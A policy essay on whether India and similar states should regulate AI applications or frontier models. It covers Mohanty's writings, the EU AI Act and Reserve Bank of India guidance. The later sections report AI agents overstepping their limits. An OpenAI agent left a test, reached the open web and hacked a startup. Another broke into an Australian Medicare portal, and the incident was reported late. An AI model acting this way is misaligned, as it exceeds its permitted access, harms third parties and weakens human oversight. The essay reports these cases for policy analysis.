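# Regulating AI applications rather than models in states with limited regulatory capacity

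## What it means to regulate an AI model or an AI application

One rule of thumb in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) is that countries such as India should regulate what people use AI for and the harm it does, sector by sector, and should not pass laws on the most advanced AI models unless the state can enforce them. This advice is associated with Amlan Mohanty, a lawyer who wrote on AI policy as a fellow at Carnegie India, a research centre in New Delhi. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, Mohanty and Sahu (2024) asked whether India needs new AI regulations and what they should look like.

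An AI model is a trained system, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, and one model can serve many purposes. An AI application is a product or service that uses a model for a particular purpose, such as scoring loan applicants or reading X-rays. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### The chain from developer to user

The developer is the company that trains the model. It can keep the model on its own computers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers. Or it can publish the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run the model. Such a model is called open-weight.

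The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or service, such as a bank, hospital or ministry. Often there is another firm between the model's developer and the deployer. For example, a firm might build a loan-scoring program on top of the model and sell that program to banks. A loan officer then reads the score, and the applicant whose loan depends on it may never learn that a model was involved in the decision.

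A law can apply at any point in this chain. It can require the developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, the firm in the middle to document its product, or the deployer to check the tool on its own customers and take responsibility for the results. It can also give the applicant a right to complain. Model rules are legal duties on whoever trains or releases a model, whatever anyone later uses it for, so they can bind a developer before it has any customers. Application rules depend on a use or a harm, so a rule on lending has no effect until somebody lends. They usually bind the organisation that puts AI to that use.

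One company can have several roles in the chain. The European Union's AI Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. A bank that builds its own scoring tool on a rented model is therefore both the tool's provider and its deployer, but it does not normally become the provider of the underlying model. Even a firm that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own data, takes on a model provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

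### Model rules in the EU AI Act

The AI Act has rules for both models and applications. Its model rules cover general-purpose models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into their own products.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out basic duties for every provider of such a model. The provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model falls into the Act's higher category, "systemic risk".

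A model belongs in that category if it has "high impact capabilities". Because capabilities are hard to measure, under the European Commission's *Article 51* a model is presumed to have them once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic steps of arithmetic. The Commission must update this threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. It can also add models that fall below the threshold, using criteria that include evaluations of capability and the number of users.

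The further duties for these models are in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- document serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model, and the computers it runs on, against cyberattack.

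These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office only since 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to investigate providers and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

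The European Commission can do more than fine model providers. Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, it can request documents and information. Under *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, with access through an API or to the source code. Under *Article 93*, it can request that the provider reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

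### Application rules in the same Act

The Act's application rules start from a list of uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists eight areas in which AI systems count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. The entries within each area are specific. The entry relevant to banks covers systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score, but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

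The list applies regardless of the size of the model inside the application. It covers even a small, cheap program if it rates borrowers, and it excludes a frontier model that only drafts the bank's newsletter.

Whoever builds a high-risk system must run a risk management process throughout its life, meet quality criteria for the data and prepare technical documentation, according to *High-risk AI systems* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The deployer has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the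 system and inform the authorities. A deployer that uses a high-risk system to score credit must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, supervise most of these systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The duties for the listed uses have been postponed until December 2027. A bank meets the Act's monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. So even in the EU, which has a single AI law, part of the monitoring of a bank's AI falls under banking regulation.

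### A bank loan under both kinds of rule

Suppose an Indian bank buys access to a foreign company's language model. The bank's software sends the model each applicant's income records and repayment history, and the model returns a recommendation to lend or refuse. A shopkeeper applies, and the bank turns her down.

If India had copied the EU's model rules, the foreign company would have to document the model's training, test the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents to an Indian authority and secure the model against attack. The bank would have no duties under these rules. They would also do little to settle whether the bank treated the shopkeeper fairly, since the developer has probably never seen this bank's applicants or its lending policy.

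India already has application rules that cover AI. On 3 December 2026 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank and banking regulator, issued guidance on the models that financial institutions use, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). Although the guidance is about "model risk", it consists of application rules, because it applies to the bank for what it does with a model and places no direct duty on the company that trained the model. It also defines "model" much more broadly than AI. The June 2026 draft, the Reserve Bank of India's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), includes even a spreadsheet that sets loan prices.

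According to EconoTimes, the final version of the guidance makes the bank accountable for the outcomes of every model it uses, including those it buys. It also includes provisions that the bank should arrange independent validation of a bought-in model even if the seller supplies a certificate, and that people should be able to override the model or switch it off. The draft has more detail on the points that would matter to the shopkeeper. Under the draft, the bank should set a higher standard of explainability for models that drive material decisions or significantly affect customers, and check for unfair treatment of particular customer groups. Its complaints procedure should cover grievances about customer-facing models.

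The draft also affects the foreign developer, but only through its contract with the bank. That contract should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate the model, and give both the bank and its supervisor audit rights. If the developer discloses too little, the bank should contain the risk, for example by limiting what it uses the model for. A developer that sells in the EU already has to write similar documentation for firms that build on its model there. An Indian bank has to negotiate for it, and a small co-operative bank will have little bargaining power.

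The two approaches call for different work from the regulator:

| | Model rules | Application rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | The foreign developer | The Indian bank |
| What the regulator must be able to inspect | Records of training, evaluations and security; incident reports | The bank's list of models, validation reports, records of human overrides, and its contract with the developer |
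| What it must be able to test | The model's capabilities and safeguards across many possible uses | The loan decisions, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex |
| What it must be able to compel | Changes to the model, limits on its release, or its withdrawal | Limits on using the model for loans, human review, or a fresh decision for the applicant |

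### State capacity and the reach of the law

State capacity is a government's practical ability to carry out its rules. It consists of expertise, staff, investigative powers, enforcement and redress. In the bank loan example, expertise means having officials who can read the bank's validation report and notice that the bank tried the model only on salaried customers in large cities. Staff means having enough of these officials to cover the eleven classes of institution in the Reserve Bank's draft, from the largest commercial banks to rural co-operatives. Investigative powers let officials demand the bank's records and test the system. Enforcement means imposing penalties the bank cannot ignore, and redress means the shopkeeper can have her application reviewed. A regulator may have some of these and lack others. If it has every legal power but nobody who understands the validation report,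 it will not find the gap in the bank's testing.

Regulating models requires different expertise. Officials must judge whether a developer's safety tests were adequate, and sometimes run their own. This is expensive even for rich governments. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That figure is only a rough guide to the scale, and it excludes the national authorities that supervise applications.

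Hiring experts would not solve the further problem of regulating a developer based abroad. If a frontier developer is on its territory, a government can send inspectors to the offices, summon engineers and get a court order for documents. It has to request cooperation from a foreign developer, because the staff who trained the model, the training records and usually the computers that run it are in another country. If the developer refuses to answer, the state can collect a fine only from what the company owns or earns in the country. The main sanction left is to restrict the company's access to the national market.

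The EU is in much the same position with the big American developers, and the AI Act addresses this in several ways. Its model rules bind anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are headquartered. Providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, as Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) notes. Refusing a request for information is itself an offence punishable by a fine, and the Commission can block access to the market, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, which names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies subject to these powers.

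India could write all of these measures into its own law. Their effect would depend on how much the developer would lose by leaving and on how strictly the government was willing to enforce them, since blocking a model hurts the people in India who rely on it. In the loan example, the bank would need another way to judge applications on the day the model became unavailable.

The state has even less power over the developer of an open-weight model. The bank can download the model and run it on its own servers, and the developer may have no office, customers or income in India. An order to withdraw the model would not remove copies already downloaded. But the bank, its licence, its records and the applicants it refused would still be in India, and the Reserve Bank could still ask the bank how it makes its loans.

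## Mohanty's case for regulating uses and harms

The advice to regulate uses before models summarizes several texts that Mohanty published between 2024 and 2026, alone or with co-authors. None of them states it as a single rule. The longest is the Carnegie India paper by Mohanty and Sahu, published on 21 November 2024. They interviewed seventeen people who work on AI policy in India, including senior officials, company executives, lawyers and academics. All are kept anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many of them held a given view. Carnegie India takes no institutional position on policy, so the recommendations are Mohanty and Sahu's own.

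Nine months earlier, Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's AI Strategy*, had criticised the government for lacking a coherent regulatory strategy and for responding to deepfakes with ad hoc advisories and legal threats. They wanted a classification of AI risks and clear rules on liability. They also expected India's light-touch approach to appeal to developing countries that did not want the rich world's "obsession with 'existential risk'" to hold them back.

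Mohanty wrote a paper on self-regulation in 2025 for the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. *AI Governance in South Asia* (Mohanty, 2026), written for the same centre, compares the policies of India, Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan.

Mohanty's website lists fellowships at Carnegie India, CeRAI and NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, as well as his own consultancy and an advisory role at the firm Flint Global. He used to lead public policy for Google in India, and he disclosed in the 2025 paper that he consults for organisations that could benefit from its findings. He also sat on the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, according to the government's press office (Press Information Bureau, 2025), so the guidelines are not independent support for his argument.

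### Tying each rule to a market failure

Mohanty and Sahu argue in their 2024 paper that the government should link every proposed rule to a specific market failure, a harm that buyers and sellers will not correct by themselves. They name externalities (harms to people outside a transaction), information asymmetry, consumer harm and the abuse of market power. In the bank loan example, the bank knows how the model scored the shopkeeper and she does not. This information asymmetry could justify a rule that makes the bank explain its decision.

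As an example of a proposal without a clear purpose, they cite a new AI law that India's IT minister wanted, which would cover contracts between creators and publishers. They could not see why the government should intervene in those contracts.

The market-failure test suits some harms better than others. A lender might profit from refusing everyone of a particular caste, and the objection to that is more about rights than markets. Mohanty and Sahu accept that regulation can also enforce principles such as fairness and privacy, but their recommendation mentions only market failures.

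### Separate issues instead of the technology

One of Mohanty and Sahu's interviewees compared regulating AI to regulating operating systems. An operating system runs almost any program, so a rule on it would affect uses that have little in common. Mohanty and Sahu recommend that policymakers deal with separate issues, such as deepfakes, and individual parts of the AI value chain, such as the data that goes into a model, instead of regulating the underlying technology.

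This is close to the rule of thumb but not identical, because a rule on training data binds the developer and is therefore a model rule. Another interviewee wanted India to look at data, models and applications separately, which also leaves room for rules on models. A senior official at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, came closest to the rule of thumb, saying that India is looking at regulating AI's applications instead of the technology. Mohanty and Sahu quote this as an example of a common view.

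Google had asked India for regulation focused on use cases, while Microsoft had proposed new laws for "highly capable AI foundation models".

A startup founder saw a difficulty with putting the duties on deployers, saying that India's competitive advantage is in building applications and that any regulation should take account of this. Application rules put the cost of compliance on Indian banks, hospitals and software firms, and largely spare the foreign companies that train the models. This makes the rules easier to enforce, but it also burdens the part of the industry India most wants to grow.

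Mohanty and Sahu also want the law to specify who is liable. The Information Technology Act of 2000 sorts online services into intermediaries, which carry other people's content, and publishers. A chatbot that writes its own answers fits neither category neatly, and one lawyer told them the definitions were "being stretched too thin".

### Ranking risks by evidence from India

Next, the government should decide which uses need attention first. Mohanty and Sahu define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. One legal expert told them that regulation should be based on risk rather than harm, because harm can be identified only after it has happened. Mohanty and Sahu accept this, but want risk estimates to draw on evidence of harm in India and to reflect how widely Indians use AI and how well they understand it.

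In 2024 they found no credible classification of this kind. NITI Aayog had published a list of "risks and considerations" without explaining what the risks were, and a draft framework from the Telecom Engineering Centre covered only fairness. They proposed five categories for further study:

- malicious uses, such as harmful AI-generated content;
- algorithmic discrimination;
- transparency failures, where people do not know how a system decides or what data it uses;
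- systemic risks, where critical sectors depend on a small number of AI systems;
- loss of control, where autonomous systems act without enough human oversight.

The government would then use these categories to identify high-risk uses of AI among those proposed. They note that high-risk uses generally include lending, credit scoring, insurance, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and justice. The EU's list of high-risk systems includes many of the same uses, so they disagree with the EU less about which uses are dangerous than about whether India should have a comprehensive law.

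The last two categories are hard to handle one sector at a time. If most Indian banks and hospitals relied on the same model, the banking regulator would see the banks' dependence and the health ministry would see the hospitals', but neither would see the combined dependence. Loss of control can begin with how a developer trains a model, before any sectoral regulator is involved. Both risks are on the paper's list, so it is hard to read the paper as an argument for ignoring them.

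Requiring local evidence works well for loan refusals, which happen every day and leave records, but badly for harms that are rare, new or start in another country. The case for regulating frontier models depends on harms like these.

### Lost benefits and the cost of compliance

Mohanty and Sahu then consider the economic benefits that regulation might reduce. They cite a government expectation that AI would add nearly $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025, and a report commissioned by Google that estimated the value of AI adoption at 33.8 trillion rupees or more by 2030. Researchers from developing countries have described missing out on such benefits as a risk in itself.

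These figures are forecasts of what AI as a whole might be worth. They do not show how much of that value a particular rule would destroy, and a requirement to explain loan refusals would presumably destroy very little.

The evidence on compliance costs is thin too. Nobody had estimated the cost of an AI law to Indian businesses, so the authors use the European Commission's estimate for the AI Act, between €1.6 billion and €3.3 billion. They concede that this is a small fraction of the EU's GDP, about 0.01 to 0.02 percent in 2022. But an economy-wide average is a poor guide to the cost for a startup with ten employees. Executives also described a psychological burden, pointing to the Apprentices Act of 1961, which gives officials wide discretion to impose fines.

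Delaying regulation can also do harm. Mohanty and Sahu mention that some people credit the Information Technology Act with helping Indian e-commerce grow, because businesses knew what the rules were. They add that the loss of rights while a government delays is hard to quantify.

### Five gaps in state capacity

Several interviewees doubted that the Indian government could carry out new AI regulations as things stood. Mohanty and Sahu grouped the reasons they gave into five:

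1. lack of technical expertise;
2. failure to issue clear and timely guidance;
3. lack of investigative powers;
4. ineffective or inconsistent enforcement;
5. lack of ways for people to complain and obtain redress.

The interviewees were discussing new AI regulation in general, not rules on models specifically. Mohanty and Sahu do not compare how hard model rules and application rules are to enforce. Most of the five gaps would also weaken application rules. The shopkeeper needs somewhere to complain, and her complaint will achieve little if the regulator cannot investigate the bank.

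The claim that a weak state should regulate uses *because* it cannot enforce rules on models is an inference from the paper's passage on capacity and two of its other recommendations, to target separate issues and to let sectoral regulators lead. The inference is reasonable, since a foreign developer is harder to inspect than a local bank, but the paper does not state it.

They treat weak capacity as fixable, and recommend either giving MeitY the resources to enforce the rules it makes or setting up a new regulator to do so. They also want an AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI systems and advises the government. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had already argued for one in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They pointed out that Britain's institute had tested five models without any regulatory powers, and suggested that domestic testing capacity could help India counteract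 burdensome regulation. A country can therefore learn about frontier models without passing a law on them, as long as the developers agree to the tests.

By 2025 Mohanty wanted the Indian institute to have a more local role. He wanted it to begin with research, testing and standards, and thought it could usefully study how deployed AI affects vulnerable communities. MeitY announced an institute, but it was not yet operating when Mohanty published the South Asia paper in February 2026.

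Mohanty and Sahu divide responsibility for the rules between three levels of government. Sectoral ministries and regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India and the telecoms regulator, would develop, monitor and enforce them. MeitY would set baseline requirements for all sectors and support voluntary codes. The Prime Minister's Office or the National Security Council Secretariat would coordinate, because both have authority across government.

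### Deepfakes, automated decisions and superintelligence

Mohanty and Sahu sort risks into three groups by the response they need. The first group needs no new regulation, because there is no evidence of harm, existing law or industrial policy can deal with the problem, or there is no pressing need yet. The second needs only official guidance or a targeted amendment to an existing law. The third needs new regulation, to address the remaining market failures and protect consumers.

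They put deepfakes in the middle group. If someone circulates a deepfake of a person without permission, several provisions may already apply, including some in the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code:

| Harm | Information Technology Act | Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating someone in order to cheat | Section 66D | Section 319 |
| Sending obscene material | Sections 67A and 67B | – |
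| Damage to a person's reputation | – | Section 356 |
| An intermediary's lack of due diligence | Section 79, with Rule 3 of the Intermediary Guidelines | – |

These provisions leave unclear whether responsibility for a deepfake lies with the person who made it, the company whose tool generated it or the platform that carried it. Mohanty and Sahu want regulators to clarify this. MeitY has since proposed amendments that would require certain platforms to detect and label synthetic content, as Mohanty reported in 2026.

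Automated decisions may need new law. Mohanty and Sahu suggest a right to object to them, a right to compensation when someone misuses AI, and new transparency duties for certain systems. Existing law has gaps. Of the four statutes they list for discrimination by AI hiring tools, one protects people with disabilities, one protects transgender people, one protects Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, and one deals with wages. A right to object would cover anyone, but people could use it only if they knew that a model had been involved in the decision.

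They see no need to regulate superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence, at this stage. They also see no need for regulation to address job losses, arguing that retraining can soften them. Mohanty explained the position on superintelligence more fully in 2025, writing that its risks were unclear and that there was no tangible evidence of harm. Both texts limit this judgement to the present, so it needs revisiting as models improve.

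In the same passage of the 2025 paper, he treats another frontier risk differently, writing that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI will likely require binding rules. He does not say whether those rules should apply to developers, but a law aimed only at uses would add little, since making such weapons is already illegal. This is the clearest departure from the rule of thumb in his own texts.

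### Self-regulation first

Mohanty and Sahu recommended that India rely on self-regulation for at least six to twelve months. They thought binding rules would be costly and lacked supporting evidence. They also advised against co-regulation, in which government and industry share the work of making and enforcing rules, until it had worked in another field. The government had turned down several co-regulation proposals from the online gaming industry, which left the industry without settled rules.

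Several interviewees were sceptical of self-regulation. One expert said that it did little to separate good actors from bad ones, and an executive doubted that the government trusted big technology companies enough for it to work.

In the 2025 paper, Mohanty defines self-regulation as voluntary, with no enforcement by courts and no civil or criminal penalty for breaking it. The pressure to comply therefore has to come from somewhere else. His suggestions include making voluntary commitments a condition of government contracts and grants, and having companies publish reports on how they test their systems. The contract and grant conditions would matter to a firm that sells to ministries but would have little effect on a lender with no government business, which may be the kind of firm the shopkeeper is dealing with.

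He also noted disagreement over whether voluntary frameworks should apply to models, applications or both, but did not settle it. He pointed out that the commitments the Biden administration obtained from American companies applied to certain frontier models.

Besides self-regulation, Mohanty and Sahu wanted Parliament to give the government reserve powers to use if evidence of a market failure appeared. The government could then create new rights for citizens, or impose duties such as testing and audits on "any class of entities". That wording is broad enough to include the developers of frontier models, so the plan would let India use these powers to regulate models later.

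The period they proposed ended in November 2025, the same month the government published its guidelines. In February 2026, Mohanty wrote that India had no plans for a separate AI law. By October, the government was preparing a consultation paper on regulating AI, including safety, deepfakes and user harm, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

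### The argument applied to South Asia

The 2026 paper extends the argument to five countries that together have 1.75 billion people and had not passed AI laws. Mohanty writes that people in the region are mainly exposed to post-deployment risks (those that arise once a system is in use), such as algorithmic bias and privacy breaches. He contrasts these with frontier safety risks, which he describes as existential risks to humanity.

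The passage gives no figures for either kind of harm. The contrast also omits harms that are neither algorithmic bias nor threats to humanity's existence, such as a cyberattack on an Indian hospital by criminals using a frontier model. Existential risks threaten South Asians too, so the claim makes most sense as a description of the harms people in the region already face.

Mohanty uses two examples to show how rules could depend on what a tool is used for. Sri Lanka has an AI tool that screens for tuberculosis, and Nepal could adapt it. Since the tool handles personal health data, the two countries would have to agree on how to anonymise the data and transfer it between them, and on who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis. If Bangladesh adapted India's flood forecasting, most of the data would be about weather and rivers, so privacy would matter much less and the rules would focus on whether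 the data was reliable and in a standard format. A single set of rules would be too loose for the tuberculosis tool or needlessly strict for flood forecasting.

Much of what Mohanty calls a "use-case orientation", however, concerns what governments should build. The five countries put useful applications in farming, health care and public services ahead of training frontier models. He admits that a narrow focus on use cases, without long-term investment in infrastructure, could leave a country with a fragile AI sector. He also admits that models from abroad need local adaptation, because their training data does not adequately represent developing countries.

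If a model handles Tamil badly, every bank and hospital that uses it in Tamil will have the same problem. Under application rules, each of them has to find the problem and work around it separately, although the developer could fix it once for all of them.

The advice to rely on existing laws also assumes that a country has suitable ones. India has consumer, data protection and criminal law to draw on, and a central bank experienced in supervising lenders. Mohanty finds that Bhutan and Nepal lack the basic legal framework for managing AI risks. Nepal's privacy law does not mention automated decisions, and its private sector operates in what he calls a "legislative vacuum" on liability for AI. Nepali software firms follow European and American data rules when they serve customers abroad, but the domestic market is largely unregulated. If a bank in Kathmandu used a model to refuse a shopkeeper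 a loan, Nepal might have to pass the kind of ordinary law that the argument assumes in India's case before it could regulate that decision.

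## The case that frontier risks cannot be left to other countries

The Reserve Bank of India has power over the banks it licenses, but a criminal who uses a frontier model to break into one of them has no licence to lose and may be in another country. AI agents raise the same problem. In these programs, a model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that an agent had gone rogue during a test, reached the open web and hacked a startup, according to Scimex's *OpenAI agent hacks startup by itself*. No bank or hospital had put that agent to work, so a rule for deployers would not have applied to anyone.

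India's general laws do not fill the gap. Policy Circle's *India could lead a third way in AI governance* points out that neither the Information Technology Act nor the data protection law deals with model safety.

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models. If none of them regulates models, their people's safety depends on a few foreign governments and on the companies. Those governments answer to their own voters, and a test that satisfies American officials may not cover attacks on Indian payment systems. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026) says that "India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence". Each country can reasonably think its own rules would change little, but together these countries have most of the world's population and many of the developers' future customers.

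The usual reply is that an unenforceable rule protects no one. This is a good reason for India not to copy the EU's model rules wholesale, but it does not show that the risk is small or that India has no other way to reduce it, so the objection stands. The events of 2026 give a better idea of what a model rule in the affected country could have achieved.

### Claude Mythos Preview and India's banks

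In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It instead gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair important software first. In an article that June, Kapoor and Zutshi, of India's Institute for Competitiveness, named seven of the main partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. None of the seven is Indian. Another 40 organisations that work on vital software could also use the model.

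Anthropic said that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos on expert-level hacking tasks that no model had completed before April 2025, and it succeeded on 73 percent of them. Mythos also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, although the tests had no active defenders or security tools.

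The Indian authorities concentrated on defence. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, warned that frontier models could support multi-stage attacks. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman pointed to the risk for banks, and from late April the Reserve Bank, the securities regulator SEBI and critical infrastructure agencies began to coordinate. Kapoor and Zutshi thought the response far from adequate. Chourasia (2026) observed in *Is India's Light Touch the Smartest Way to Govern AI?* that SEBI's advisory of 5 May largely repeated its existing cybersecurity guidelines.

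An Indian ban on releasing dangerous models would only have required what Anthropic had already done. India's problem was closer to a lack of access. It reportedly asked for access to Mythos for its own companies, which would have let them look for flaws before attackers did. A narrower model rule might have helped, such as one requiring any developer that sells AI in India to tell CERT-In about serious flaws its models find in software Indian banks use. However, a government list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to thieves and spies.

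Security duties on banks and utilities work fairly well in this case. A bank that installs updates quickly and limits what each employee can reach is harder to attack with any model, and the Reserve Bank can inspect both practices. Some protection also comes from abroad. Mozilla identified 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and Indian users benefit too when it repairs them. But the objection still holds for harms that good defences cannot stop. A bank cannot install a repair that does not exist yet, and better passwords do not protect against a model that helps somebody make a pathogen.

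### The OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

A rule on models would have been more useful in Australia. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed most of the timeline from documents tabled in parliament, and the last date comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

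| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the portal |
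| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor. The delay is more worrying, because OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record what its agent had done and another four to tell the Australian government. OpenAI has since said it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but should have shared its early findings sooner.

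If Australian law had given developers three days to report such an incident, the government could have known in mid-August. The deadline would not have shortened the preceding eight weeks unless the law also required OpenAI to monitor its agents, and officials in Canberra would have struggled to check that it did. A reporting duty would also have to include models that a developer uses only internally. The EU's model rules apply to companies that offer a model in the EU, and similar wording in Australia would not have covered this agent, because nobody there could buy it.

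Rules on uses could not have applied to OpenAI, because Services Australia was the victim and had deployed nothing. Criminal law may not have applied either. Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

The Australian government now wants rules for AI models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A new regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly", and the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. Officials are also considering making it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. This is still a plan, and the 18 recommendations that the government accepted create no reporting duty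 and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

Australia is much richer per person than India, but its AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's warning email arrived. Receiving reports is far cheaper than testing models, but somebody has to read them the day they come in and know whom to call.

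The government improved its defences without waiting for new laws. In September it ordered departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). A human hacker might have found the same flaw in the portal, so it was worth repairing whatever happened to OpenAI.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

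On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models, and told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

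This case supports the objection most strongly of the four. American officials may know which Indian systems are exposed before Indian officials do, and American intelligence agencies could have their own uses for the information. The Record reported that the US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, but Britain is a close intelligence ally.

An Indian model rule could oblige every developer with Indian customers to tell the Indian government about discoveries of this kind. But the US government might order the companies to keep quiet, and they would presumably obey it rather than India. Moving Indian banks to the post-quantum standards, however, needs no cooperation from either company, and the Reserve Bank could set a deadline without knowing which algorithm is weak.

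### Open-weight models

Restricting a dangerous model gives defenders time only until an open-weight model catches up. In December 2026, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public release. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. If that gap persists, by the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download a model about as good at hacking as today's best public ones.

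India could forbid local websites and cloud companies to host such a model. That would stop law-abiding Indian firms from using it for ordinary work, but criminals would still download it from elsewhere. The reply that such rules are unenforceable is right in this case, at least for rules that India makes alone. China could still stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model, so India's best chance of preventing a dangerous release is to persuade the Chinese government to block it.

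Security duties are most useful in this case because they work even when nobody knows which model the attacker used. Australia's cybersecurity agency issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80 percent more than the year before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). AI may not explain the whole increase, but the defence minister's advice to update computers and "harden their systems" was sound whatever the cause.

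### India's leverage over frontier developers

Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argued that countries such as India and Singapore could affect whether anyone builds AI capable of causing a global catastrophe. They made four claims, about computing power, labour, open models and diplomacy. Three years later, some have held up better than others.

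In 2023 India had 18 supercomputers from a national programme, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced data centres there with a capacity of more than a gigawatt. Abungu and colleagues wanted India to make developers report large training runs on government machines, to make private operators check who their customers were, and to inspect data centres at random. India has plenty of hardware that such rules could cover. *India's AI Gambit*, from the Delhi think tank NatStrat, counts 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train AI, and recommends at least doubling them by 2028. If each performed 400 trillion operations a second and all of them could work together, they would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, in about eight days. The chips belong to separate clusters, so this is an upper limit on how fast they could reach it.

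India could therefore enforce model rules on its own territory, which people who advise regulating only applications tend to overlook. But the rules would give it little power over OpenAI or Anthropic, which can train their models elsewhere. Abungu and colleagues themselves thought American regulation was "probably the key way" to restrain the leading companies.

The argument from labour has weakened the most over time. Developers often improve a model with human feedback, in which people compare its answers and further training makes it more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Workers in poorer countries did much of this work. OpenAI hired Sama, a firm with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, which reportedly paid its Kenyan labellers about $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggested raising wages and taxes in the industry, so that highly capable AI would cost more to build. They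 conceded that the companies might simply pay, and that other methods might replace human feedback. Developers now also rely heavily on automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly. A more basic flaw in the proposal is that human feedback is also one way developers teach models to refuse harmful requests, so taxing it would make this safety training more expensive too.

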